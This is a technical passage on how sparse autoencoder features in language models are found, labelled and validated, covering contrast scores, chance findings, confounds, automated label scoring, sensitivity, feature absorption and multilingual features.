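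Taking the maximum activation finds features that respond to a single word anywhere in the text. The mean would dilute them. In a text of 60 tokens, the activations above would average 0.13. However, the maximum ignores repetition, so *Latent Terms* (2026) sums the activations when using SAE features for document search, which worked slightly better than taking the maximum.

The best pooling method depends on the purpose. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared pooling methods for detecting environmental, social and governance topics in text. Using the last token's value worked best for environmental topics, while the maximum across tokens worked best for social and governance topics.

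### Contrast scores

The pooled values then go into a contrast score. Suppose feature A fires on nine of ten disease prompts and three of ten negatives, always with an activation of 2. Feature B fires on four of the disease prompts with an activation of 8, and on none of the negatives.

| Contrast score | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean activation | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Difference in firing frequency | 0.6 | 0.4 |
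| Ratio of firing frequencies | 3 | infinite |
| Cohen's *d* | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

ROC-AUC is the probability that a random positive has a higher value than a random negative, with ties counting as half. Three of the scores rank feature A first, and the other two rank feature B first. Feature A has higher sensitivity and feature B has higher precision, so the choice of score partly determines whether the top-ranked features tend to miss positives or activate on negatives.

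In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked features by Cohen's *d* on 1,000 texts with step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 without. They cut the texts into 64-token pieces, took each feature's maximum activation, and kept the top 100 features. Ranking by ROC-AUC or the frequency ratio instead gave similar overall results, so the choice of score may matter less with thousands of texts than with twenty.

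Some searches use no negative examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) looks for features that take part in a task regardless of the question. It keeps features that fire on the final token of at least 90% of all examples, and applies the same 90% test within families of similar prompts. Between 4 and 78 features passed, depending on the task and the type of SAE. This rule suits a search for features common to every prompt, but a feature that fires on all text would also pass.

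### Personality features from 500 pairs

In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) applied the method to the "Big Five" personality traits, using SAEs for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For each trait, a Qwen model wrote 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair begin with the same situation, such as a boss relying on the narrator to finish a project that day. One continues with how someone who scores high on the trait would react (organising the work carefully), and the other with how a low scorer would react (putting it off).

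The researchers took each feature's maximum over the tokens and compared how often it fired on the two sides:

$$\Delta f_i = \left| P(f_{i,\text{high}} > 0) - P(f_{i,\text{low}} > 0) \right|.$$

They kept a feature if the counts differed by more than 80 sentences out of 500 and it fired on more than 20% of the sentences on at least one side. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. If a feature fired on 20% of sentences regardless of the trait, and the sentences were independent, the difference between the counts would have a standard deviation of about 13.

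To check whether the results depended on wording, the researchers had another Qwen model paraphrase all the pairs, then applied the same thresholds again. The feature they had chosen to represent each trait still passed. The counts below are for the paraphrases, and precision and sensitivity are calculated from them for the high end of each trait.

| Trait | Fires on high (of 500) | Fires on low (of 500) | Precision | Sensitivity |
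|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 224 | 64 | 78% | 45% |
| Conscientiousness | 349 | 20 | 95% | 70% |
| Extraversion | 446 | 148 | 75% | 89% |
| Neuroticism | 252 | 101 | 71% | 50% |
| Openness | 208 | 113 | 65% | 42% |

This makes it unlikely that the features respond only to particular phrases in the original sentences. Zhang and colleagues also say that it confirms the features' "semantic depth", but the paraphrases don't establish that because they change little besides the wording. Each one is still a single English sentence with the same situation followed by a first-person reaction, and a model from the same family wrote both versions.

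The example pair that Zhang and colleagues print is about comforting someone after a break-up. The high scorer's reaction begins "so I" and the low scorer's begins "but I", and the paraphrases keep "so" and "but". If many pairs follow this pattern, a feature for contrast between clauses could pass both rounds. A feature for socially approved behaviour could also pass both, since careful work is more socially approved than putting things off.

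In the high-scoring sentences, 86% of the tokens that most strongly activated the conscientiousness feature were full stops. The low-scoring sentences also end in full stops, but the feature fired on few of them, so it isn't simply a punctuation feature. It probably responds to information about the whole sentence that the model has accumulated by the end. That information could be conscientiousness, approval or the choice of connecting word, and the pairs can't show which.

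Zhang and colleagues also tested candidate features by steering the model with them. Psychologists judged that only 138 of 723 changed the output in the expected way, so features that showed a strong contrast in the input often lacked a matching effect on the output.

### Chance finds

Small prompt sets have a further problem, which is the number of features competing for the top places. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, and each fires on 2% of texts at random, whatever they are about. A researcher runs ten prompts about diseases and 60 about other things, and looks for features that fire on at least three of the ten and none of the 60. Such a feature looks specialised. The probability that any one feature qualifies by luck is

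$$\left[\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.02^{k}\,0.98^{10-k}\right]\times 0.98^{60} \approx 0.00086 \times 0.298 \approx 0.00026.$$

This is about one in 3,900, but with 16,384 features the researcher should expect 4.2 such features. If the 70 prompts form seven categories of ten, and the researcher searches for features of each category, the expected number rises to about 29. A person reading three sentences that activate one of these features could probably find something the sentences have in common.

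The calculation assumes that every feature has the same firing rate and that its firing on one text is independent of its firing on another. (The expected number doesn't require different features to be independent of one another.) Real rates vary widely, and the result depends on them:

| Share of texts on which each feature fires | At least 3 of 10 | None of 60 | Expected chance finds |
|---|---|---|---|
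| 0.1% | 0.00001% | 94% | 0.002 |
| 0.5% | 0.0015% | 74% | 0.2 |
| 2% | 0.086% | 30% | 4.2 |
| 5% | 1.15% | 4.6% | 8.7 |
| 10% | 7.0% | 0.18% | 2.1 |

Very rare features almost never fire on at least three positive prompts, and very common ones rarely stay inactive on all the negative prompts. The pooling rule changes how often a feature counts as firing on a prompt. If only the last token counts, a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens fires on about 0.1% of prompts. If any token counts and the prompts are 20 tokens long, it fires on about 2% of prompts, assuming that tokens are independent. That difference alone raises the expected number of false finds from almost zero to four.

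Researchers can detect these features by testing them on new prompts. If the researcher writes ten new disease prompts and 60 new negatives and applies the same rule, each chance find has a one in 3,900 probability of passing again. Requiring only that a feature fire on at least one of the ten new disease prompts would still remove 82% of them. The disease feature from the earlier worked example, which has a sensitivity of 38% and very few false alarms, would pass the full test about 70% of the time. The new prompts also give a fairer estimate of sensitivity, because a chance find that fired on 30% of the original disease prompts will fire on about 2% of the new ones.

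*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026), a small study, illustrates the problem. Lee ran 85 prompts through Gemma-3-4B and examined 16,384 features at the last token. The prompts came from 17 seed cases, such as the liar paradox, each with three rewordings and a coherent control. Feature 753 fired on three of the 32 paradox prompts (9%) and on none of the other 53.

If a feature fires on exactly three of the 85 prompts for reasons unrelated to paradox, the probability that all three are paradoxes is

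$$\frac{32}{85}\times\frac{31}{84}\times\frac{30}{83}\approx 5\%.$$

So if 20 such features exist among the 16,384, one of them should show this pattern by chance. The three prompts could also be versions of a single paradox, and the feature might then be specific to that paradox. Lee calls the features only candidates and notes that the same 85 prompts were used both to select them and to show their selectivity.

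Another way to estimate how many finds are due to chance is to shuffle the category names among the prompts many times and count how many features pass each time. This uses the features' actual firing rates, so there is no need to assume a rate such as 2%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. Its title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish because it didn't correct for the number of tests.

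Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gives each feature an artificial counterpart with similar correlations but no connection to the category, and selects the feature only if it predicts the category sufficiently better than its counterpart. Of the 512 most active features in an SAE for a small model, the method selected 129 as related to the sentiment of film reviews, with a target of no more than 10% false positives among those selected, on average. This guarantee depends on approximating the activations with a normal distribution, which may fit poorly when many of them are zero. The method also tests only whether a feature is associated with sentiment, so it could correctly select a feature for the word "dull" even though "negative sentiment" would be the wrong label for it.

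### Confounds that fresh prompts keep

Testing on new prompts filters out features that matched a category by chance. But new prompts from the same author will often share properties with the old ones that have nothing to do with the concept. If all ten disease prompts follow the template "The patient was diagnosed with ...", a feature for that phrase will fire on all ten, and on ten more that name different diseases, so the disease label will seem perfectly confirmed. Shuffling the category names won't reveal the mistake either, because the feature really is associated with the category in these prompts.

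Prompt length can have a similar effect if a feature counts as active on a prompt when it fires on any token. A feature that fires at random on 0.1% of tokens will fire on about 2% of 20-token prompts and 6% of 60-token prompts. If the disease prompts are longer than the negatives, many features will therefore seem to be specific to disease. Differences in punctuation can also mislead, for example if the disease prompts are full sentences and the negatives are headlines.

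An author can control some of this in the design. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies subject-verb agreement with 32,000 prompts, built from ten sentence templates, 40 subject words and 20 distractor words, with each word in singular and plural. Only the subject's number affects which verb is correct. The singular and plural versions of a prompt have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same positions. The paper uses different templates and words to select features and to test them, so a feature tied to one template should fail the test. This kind of control is easier for grammar than for diseases, where the concept has no fixed place in a sentence.

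Vocabulary is the hardest confound to remove, since texts about a concept tend to use the same words. Ma and colleagues tested for this in features that seemed to detect reasoning by inserting a few of each feature's most activating tokens into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the top 100 features became significantly more active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. That range includes small effects, and the researchers tried several ways of inserting tokens and counted the strongest result, which makes a positive result more likely, but in the main experiments the effect was large for 23% to 66% of the features. The features had been found by comparing 2,000 texts, so a bigger sample would not have corrected the label "reasoning". Ma and colleagues also examined 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted tokens, using texts written to refute a reasoning label,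 and the label held for none of them.

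## Scoring labels on unseen and generated text

Ma and colleagues refuted the label "reasoning" with texts written for that purpose. To check thousands of labels, researchers score them automatically. Some methods give a language model the label and unseen text, then grade its predictions of where the feature fires. Others have a model write new text and count how often the feature fires on it.

### Predicting activations from a label

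Bills and colleagues introduced *simulation* together with their method for writing labels. It has three steps:

1. Collect excerpts that were not used to write the label, usually a mix of top-activating and random ones.
2. Give a language model the label and an excerpt, and ask it to predict the feature's activation on every token.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the true activations $f_t$:

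$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(f_t - \bar{f})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (f_t - \bar{f})^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the true activations. But a label that is too broad can still score well, as EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, pointed out in 2024. Suppose the earlier feature for "don't stop" and "can't stop" has the label "stop", and fires with an activation of 1 on ten of the 1,000 tokens in the excerpts. If "stop" appears nowhere else in the excerpts, the score is 1. If it appears ten more times, half of the predicted activations are wrong, but the score is still 0.70.

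Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced these numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions. Their simplest method, *detection*, works on whole excerpts:

1. Collect 100 excerpts on which the feature fires, with equal numbers from each tenth of its activations, and 100 on which it doesn't.
2. Show a language model the label and five excerpts at a time, in random order, and ask which ones fit the label.
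3. Calculate the share of correct answers. Guessing gives about 0.5.

*Fuzzing* applies the same idea to tokens. Each excerpt has some tokens marked, either the ones on which the feature fires or others chosen at random, and the model judges whether they fit the label. In EleutherAI's early tests, the scoring model did badly on excerpts with randomly chosen tokens marked, perhaps because the task was too hard for it.

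A difference between a label's detection and fuzzing scores can show what the label is missing. One feature in Gemma-2-9B fires on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". Its label begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the marked "is" fits that description. It scored 0.43 on detection, because it doesn't specify the context in which the word has to appear, and linking verbs also appear in many sentences that don't activate the feature.

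Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring labels for 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $18,700 by token-by-token simulation. Human ratings of 81 labels correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

### Easy comparison texts

If the scoring model always judges correctly whether a text fits the label, the detection score is the average of two probabilities:

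$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{label fits} \mid \text{feature fires}) + P(\text{label does not fit} \mid \text{feature silent})\big].$$

The probability for firing texts is the feature's precision. Poor sensitivity can lower only the probability for silent texts, usually by very little. In the earlier set of 1,000 texts, the disease feature had a precision of 95%, and 898 of the 960 silent texts did not mention a disease. Its detection score would be about 94%, although it fires on only 38% of disease texts.

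The effect is even smaller for rare concepts. If a share $p$ of all texts fits the label, the feature has sensitivity $s$, and it fires on a share $q$ of all texts, then

$$P(\text{label fits} \mid \text{feature silent}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{1-q}.$$

If a concept appears in 0.1% of texts, only about 0.1% of the texts where the feature is silent will contain it, even if the feature misses the concept nearly every time. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their data, so this is the normal case. They also note that random silent texts can't show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a certain context, because the word seldom appears in them.

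A researcher can make the test harder by choosing silent texts that are closer to the label. For the disease feature, the score then changes as follows:

| Silent comparison texts | Share that mention a disease | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.5% | 94% |
| Half chosen for mentioning a disease, half for not | 50% | 72.5% |
| All chosen for mentioning a disease | 100% | 47.5% |

The feature and its label are the same in every row. A detection score therefore means little without a description of the comparison texts.

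EleutherAI proposed testing a feature's label on texts that activate neighbouring features. A neighbour of a "diseases" feature might fire on symptoms or medicines, so these texts would test where the label stops applying. However, neighbouring features often fire on the same text, and EleutherAI's first attempt did not fully account for this. Paulo and colleagues cite other work in which a large share of labels could not distinguish a feature from similar ones.

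### Typical scores and baselines

Even with random comparison texts, typical labels are far from perfect. These are median scores from Paulo and colleagues:

| What the label describes | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature, with a label chosen at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Feature of an SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Neuron in Gemma-2-9B (32 most active per token) | 0.62 | 0.59 |
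| SAE feature in Gemma-2-9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| SAE feature in Gemma-2-9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| SAE feature in Llama-3.1-8B, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Labels written by a person or by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as those written by Llama 3.1 70B, so a better label writer would not necessarily raise the scores much.

The choice of examples matters more for some features than for others. For one feature, the label from the top examples described a buffer as something that separates or protects. The label from the whole activation range also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, which raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The top examples worked better for a feature for food and leftovers. They led to a label about food that scored 0.89, while examples from the whole range led to a vague label about prepositions and articles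 that scored 0.54. On average, sampling from the whole range was slightly better.

The random SAE in the table is a control whose features are random directions in a trained language model's activations. Their labels score barely above chance, so trained SAEs find directions that are easier to describe than random ones.

A stricter control, of the kind *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, would randomize the language model's own weights and then train an SAE on its activity. Even a random model gives each token its own vector, so the SAE could learn a feature for the word "stop". The label "stop" would be correct and score well, although the model had learned nothing about language. A high score therefore shows that a label fits the text that activates a feature, but not that the feature reflects something the model learned.

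### Writing new text from the label

In *generation scoring*, a language model receives the label and writes, say, ten texts that should activate the feature. The score is the share of them that do. This estimates sensitivity if the texts represent the concept fairly. EleutherAI tried it on 300 labels for a GPT-2 SAE and found that a significant fraction did not lead to text that activated the feature.

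Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had already used this kind of test on neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, where they tested whether explanations could produce activating text. According to Paulo and colleagues, the 2023 paper also showed that existing scores were a poor guide to whether an explanation predicts the effect of intervening on a neuron.

Scoring labels on generated text can reveal problems that detection misses. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) scored labels for two sizes of SAE on Gemma-2-2B using detection and clarity, which compares a feature's activations on texts written from the label with its activations on random texts. Clarity is 0 when the two sets of activations are no different and 1 when they separate completely. For labels written with a version of Paulo and colleagues' method, average detection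 fell only from 0.86 with 16,000 features to 0.85 with 65,000, while clarity fell from 0.59 to 0.45.

A high generation score can be misleading. If a feature that fires only on "don't stop" is labelled "stop", a model asked for sentences with "stop" might write ten that contain "don't stop", and the overly broad label would pass. A low score doesn't show whether the problem is with the label or the feature.

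### Measuring sensitivity without a label

Tian and colleagues removed this ambiguity by testing features without labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts that activate it, with the activating tokens marked. Ten were top-activating examples, and five were a sample weighted towards strong activations. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts with the same properties. For a feature that fires on "resource" in text about programming, one new text was a question about how to configure the resource directory in a Python web application. A feature's sensitivity is the share of its ten new texts that activate it.

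In early trials, a model that was shown examples of a feature wrote new texts that were less likely to activate it when the prompt also included an automatic label, apparently because some labels were too general or imprecise.

The main results come from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Most of the features tested had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (1.7%) had 0.2 or less. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24. So a feature with a high interpretability score is somewhat more likely to have high sensitivity, but the score can't replace measuring sensitivity directly.

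With only ten texts per feature, some of the low scores will be due to chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 has about a 3% chance of firing on five texts or fewer, if the texts are independent. If all 1,347 features were like this, on average about 44 would score 0.5 or less, but fewer than one would score 0.2 or less. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the scores of the 23 worst features.

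Low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable texts. Tian and colleagues checked this by showing people several activating examples and one further text, without saying where it came from. The annotators, who included at least one member of the team, rated 102 such texts:

| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New text that did not activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples, one text "unrelated" |
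| Another real activating example | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Text written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

Most of the texts that failed to activate a feature looked to a human reader just like texts that activate it. People may still have overlooked a consistent difference, such as the exact words before the target. Three of the eight interpretable features that fired on none of their new texts may have failed because those texts began with the target words.

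These figures describe a selected group of features. Tian and colleagues kept a feature only if they could find 15 activating excerpts in two million tokens and it still fired on at least 90% of those excerpts after they were cut to about 20 tokens. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled from the million-feature SAE remained. The filtering keeps the effects of shortening the text from being mistaken for poor sensitivity, but it also removes rare features and those that depend on a long context. In a separate set of 112 smaller SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.83 before the 90% filter and 0.98 after it. The 6% figure may therefore be too low for features in general.

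Sensitivity also declined as SAEs grew. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The decline remained after adjusting for how often features fire, and it appeared in all seven types of SAE tested. In Paulo and colleagues' scores, the larger of the two Gemma SAEs had the better labels. Larger SAEs may therefore have features that are easier to describe but less reliable as detectors.

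### Two ways to miss a text

One cause of misses is *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the text that fits both. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption*. Tian and colleagues describe how a mathematics feature may not activate on text about algebra because an algebra feature activates instead.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the model's activity on an algebra text is the sum of a direction for mathematics and a direction for what is particular to algebra, $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{m} + \mathbf{a}$. The SAE can reconstruct this perfectly in two ways:

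| Features that fire | Reconstruction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics ($\mathbf{m}$) and algebra ($\mathbf{a}$) | $\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{a}$ | $2\lambda$ |
| Algebra alone, with direction $\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{a}$ | $\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{a}$ | $\lambda$ |

The second solution has a lower loss, so training favours it. The mathematics feature must then not activate on algebra, or the reconstruction would contain $\mathbf{m}$ twice. Its browser page would show examples from geometry, calculus and statistics, so "mathematics" would seem an excellent label.

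A disease feature could have the same kind of gap if the SAE has a separate feature for a common disease such as malaria. The model would still represent malaria as a disease, but in the malaria feature's direction, so someone monitoring for diseases would need to watch both features. Absorption may also contribute to sensitivity declining as SAEs get larger, since larger SAEs have more specific features.

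A feature in a TopK SAE can also fail to activate on a relevant text because only the $k$ highest-ranked features are active. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* examines this in GPT-2, using paraphrases by GPT-4o. In an SAE with $k = 128$, one feature ranked 128th on a sentence beginning "Ad blockers are often painted as the enemy of online publishers" and 134th on a paraphrase with nearly the same meaning, so it was active only on the original.

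This example shows how selection works, but the feature may have been inactive on the original sentence too. These SAEs set any negative score to zero after selecting the top 128, and features near the cut-off often have negative scores. The paper's sensitivity figures count only features that were active on the original.

The same pattern appears on a larger scale. Of the active features closest to the cut-off, 94% stopped being active when the text was paraphrased, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. Common features were stable, but for rare ones (active on between 0.5% and 5% of activation vectors), average sensitivity fell from 0.65 to 0.50 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128. A larger $k$ admits more features with low scores, and small changes in wording can reorder them.

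The result seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues' findings that sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs and higher when more features were active. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* finds almost no effect of size in GPT-2 and a harmful effect of a larger $k$ on rare features. But its GPT-2 SAEs have at most 12,288 features, compared with up to a million in Gemma Scope. In its check on Gemma-2-9B, where $k$ stayed at 64, sensitivity fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65, as the SAE grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, so their features don't compete for a fixed number of active slots. The GPT-2 tests also average all the token vectors in a text before applying the SAE, although the SAE learned from single tokens, so it isn't clear how far the results carry over to ordinary use.

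A training method that keeps active features above their closest competitors on the paraphrase raised rare-feature sensitivity on new texts from 0.47 to 0.56 in GPT-2, but made no real difference in Gemma. A simpler precaution when testing a label on an existing TopK SAE is to check the encoder scores as well as the activations, to see whether an inactive feature just missed the cut-off or its score collapsed.

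### More testable labels

A more precise label would avoid some misses. Boggust and colleagues replaced free-text labels with a small formal language. A *symbol* matches an exact string, so `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color". A *lexeme* matches a word and its grammatical forms, so `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "coloring". A *field* matches words with related meanings, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue". A label can also restrict any of these to a particular context.

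This forces the labelling model to give a specific label. For example, one of Neuronpedia's two labels for the "prompt" feature would become a field or lexeme with a context, and the other would become a lexeme without one. That would make it clearer which texts could refute each label.

The structured labels were also shorter and more consistent. Given five different samples of a feature's examples, the labelling model produced identical structured labels 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for two free-text methods. In a study, 24 people who work in AI read a label and wrote phrases that should activate the feature, along with a near miss that should not. The structured labels led to a larger difference in activation between the phrases and the near misses for 9 of 12 features. One free-text label for a feature that fires on "expected to" added that the phrase indicates anticipation,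 which misled a participant into writing a near miss that strongly activated the feature.

Boggust and colleagues describe the structured labels as about as accurate as free text, but this depends on the score. The structured labels' clarity scores were within 0.02 of those for the better free-text method in all three SAEs, while their detection scores were 0.05 to 0.07 lower. Slightly narrower labels would probably produce this pattern. Detection with random comparison texts does little to penalise broad labels, so the lower score isn't strong evidence that the structured labels are worse.

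Researchers can also revise labels after testing them. EleutherAI suggested showing the labelling model its earlier labels, their scores and new examples, so that it can improve the labels step by step. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also treats labels as open to refutation and revision. How much revision helps depends on the test texts, since a label can only improve in response to failures that the tests reveal.

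In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) label a new feature without using text that activates it, such as the top examples in a feature browser. They insert the feature's decoder direction into a language model whose later layers they have trained to describe such directions in words. The method also works on features it was not trained on and on separately trained SAEs. The labels still need testing on text, because the decoder direction doesn't determine when a feature fires.

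### Test text from the same source

Test excerpts and labelling examples usually come from the same collection. Paulo and colleagues drew both from a ten-million-token sample of RedPajama, a large web-based collection. Boggust and colleagues took their activating excerpts from Neuronpedia.

The choice of text collection affects which features a researcher can test. In one Gemma-2-9B SAE, 15% of features never fired on the RedPajama sample, compared with only 1% on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data. The features that did fire had similar label scores on both collections, with median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76.

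Generated text can have the same limitation. Tian and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to avoid "new types of variation not present in the example set". This suited their purpose, which was to test whether a feature fires reliably on the kind of text that already activates it. But if all 15 examples are English prose, the new texts will be English prose too, and the test can't detect a failure in another language or format.

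Such a failure would barely show even in a large random sample. Suppose one disease text in a thousand is in Serbian, and a disease feature fires on 95% of the others but none of the Serbian ones. Its overall sensitivity would still be 94.9%.

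## Parallel text in several languages and scripts

Parallel text, the same content written in several languages or scripts, can expose a failure like this. If a disease feature fires on an English sentence, a researcher can run the model on the Serbian translation and see whether the feature fires again.

Studies of this kind have found features that respond to a concept in many languages, and others that respond to one language whatever the text is about. A label such as "diseases and conditions" doesn't show how much a feature depends on the language of the text.

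### Features that cross languages

Templeton and colleagues took the opening of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek, Korean and Vietnamese, and removed any English in brackets. In every language, the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the SAE. The spelling of the name can't explain this, because the Russian text translates it into the Russian words for "golden gates" and the Greek text spells out the English sounds in Greek letters.

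The team offered this only as a basic check, and it is easy to pass. The opening of an encyclopaedia article contains many clues, such as mentions of a suspension bridge, a strait and San Francisco. The bridge also has only one or two names in each language, whereas "diseases and conditions" covers thousands of words. A single text per language shows that the feature can fire in that language, but not how often it does.

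There is broader evidence for grammar. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, examined 23 languages in two models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Their method had three steps:

1. For each language and grammatical concept, such as past tense or plural number, train a simple classifier to detect the concept from the activity in the model's middle layer.
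2. Estimate how much each SAE feature influences the classifier's output, and keep the 32 most influential features.
3. Compare the lists for the same concept across languages.

The overlap reached 50% for some concepts, which means that two lists of 32 features share about 21. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Different grammatical concepts shared only 14% of their multilingual features on average, so features that matter for every grammatical task don't fully explain the overlap.

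Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every feature that was on the lists of at least two languages. Average accuracy for Llama 3 fell to 61%, close to chance. When they removed only the most widely shared quarter of these features, accuracy still fell to 64%. A fairly small group of features therefore carried most of the grammatical information that the classifiers used across many languages.

Content features may not be as general as grammatical ones. Nearly every sentence contains a singular or plural noun, so the model and the SAE were trained on far more examples of grammatical number than of malaria. Brinkmann and colleagues also searched specifically for features that several languages share, and a feature picked from a browser may not be shared in this way.

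### Features tied to one language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for the opposite kind of feature. They used FLORES, a benchmark that consists of English sentences and their translations, and ran 100 of the sentences through three models in ten languages. Their score for feature $s$ and language $L$ is

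$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L,$$

where $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's mean activation in that language and $\gamma_s^L$ is the average of its means in the other nine. In layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, feature 13788 had a high mean on Chinese and a very low one on everything else. Most languages had one feature that scored well above the rest.

These features also respond to the language of the preceding text. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write short sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. The Spanish feature was more active on a French or Korean noun after a Spanish opening than when the noun stood alone, and the feature for the noun's own language was less active. The effect was stronger for French than for Korean, and stronger in deeper layers. Putting the Serbian word for malaria into an English sentence is therefore a poor substitute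 for a Serbian sentence, because the model will represent the word partly as English.

The score is a difference between means, so it favours features with large activations. A feature with a mean of 120 in French and 100 elsewhere scores 20, while one with a mean of 15 in French and 0 elsewhere scores 15. A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a feature is specific to one language. In six layers of Gemma-2-2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

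Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, used firing frequency instead. For each feature, they calculated the share of tokens on which it fires in each of 15 languages, scaled these shares so that they add up to 1, and measured how evenly they are spread with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{15} p_k \ln p_k.$$

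The entropy of a feature's firing across the 15 languages ranges from 0, if it fires only on one language such as Thai, to ln 15, or about 2.7, if it fires equally often in all of them. A feature counted as specific to a language if it fired on more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of its texts, and less than half as often in every other language. Of about two million features in Llama-3.2-1B, 540 met these criteria. Most of them were in the middle to late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers.

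Some of the other two million features may also depend on language, because the thresholds admit only features that fire very often. A disease feature that fired only on English would be active on far fewer than 10% of English tokens, so this method would not find it. Deng and colleagues' score would also rank it low, since a feature that rarely fires has a small mean. Both methods find features for a language itself, rather than content features that work in only one language.

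Andrylie and colleagues also had a language model label their features, and they published the labels for two English-specific features. One label describes "conversational and narrative fragments", with filler words and idioms. The other describes structural elements of formal writing, such as numbers, dates and conjunctions. Neither label mentions English, so a reader would expect the second feature to fire on a German report. The labels for the language-specific features had a median detection score of 0.75, which is typical for SAE features, so readers can't detect this kind of omission from an ordinary score.

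### Romanised text and Serbian's two scripts

Changing the script without changing the language gives a narrower test. One way is to romanise the text, or convert it to Latin letters. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used software to romanise sentences in Hindi, Chinese and other languages from FLORES+, a later version of the same benchmark. They applied the entropy method separately to the native and romanised versions to find the features associated with each.

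The Jaccard overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero. Even romanised Hindi with and without accents had largely separate sets. The results were similar in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, although these larger models could translate romanised text reasonably well. The researchers also shuffled the words in each sentence and repeated the search. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the overlap with the original was often above 0.7, so noise in the selection method alone does not explain the low figures for romanised text.

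Serbian gives a different impression. Serbs write their language in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed mapping converts one script to the other without losing anything. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared 30 Serbian sentences in the two scripts, using Gemma 3 models of five sizes. These are the mean overlaps across all models and layers tested:

| Texts compared | Jaccard overlap |
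|---|---|
| Same sentence in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Original in one script, paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, the same sentence in two scripts had an overlap of 0.50, compared with 0.42 for unrelated sentences. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.65 and 0.21. The gap attributable to content was therefore much wider in the larger model, at 0.44 rather than 0.08.

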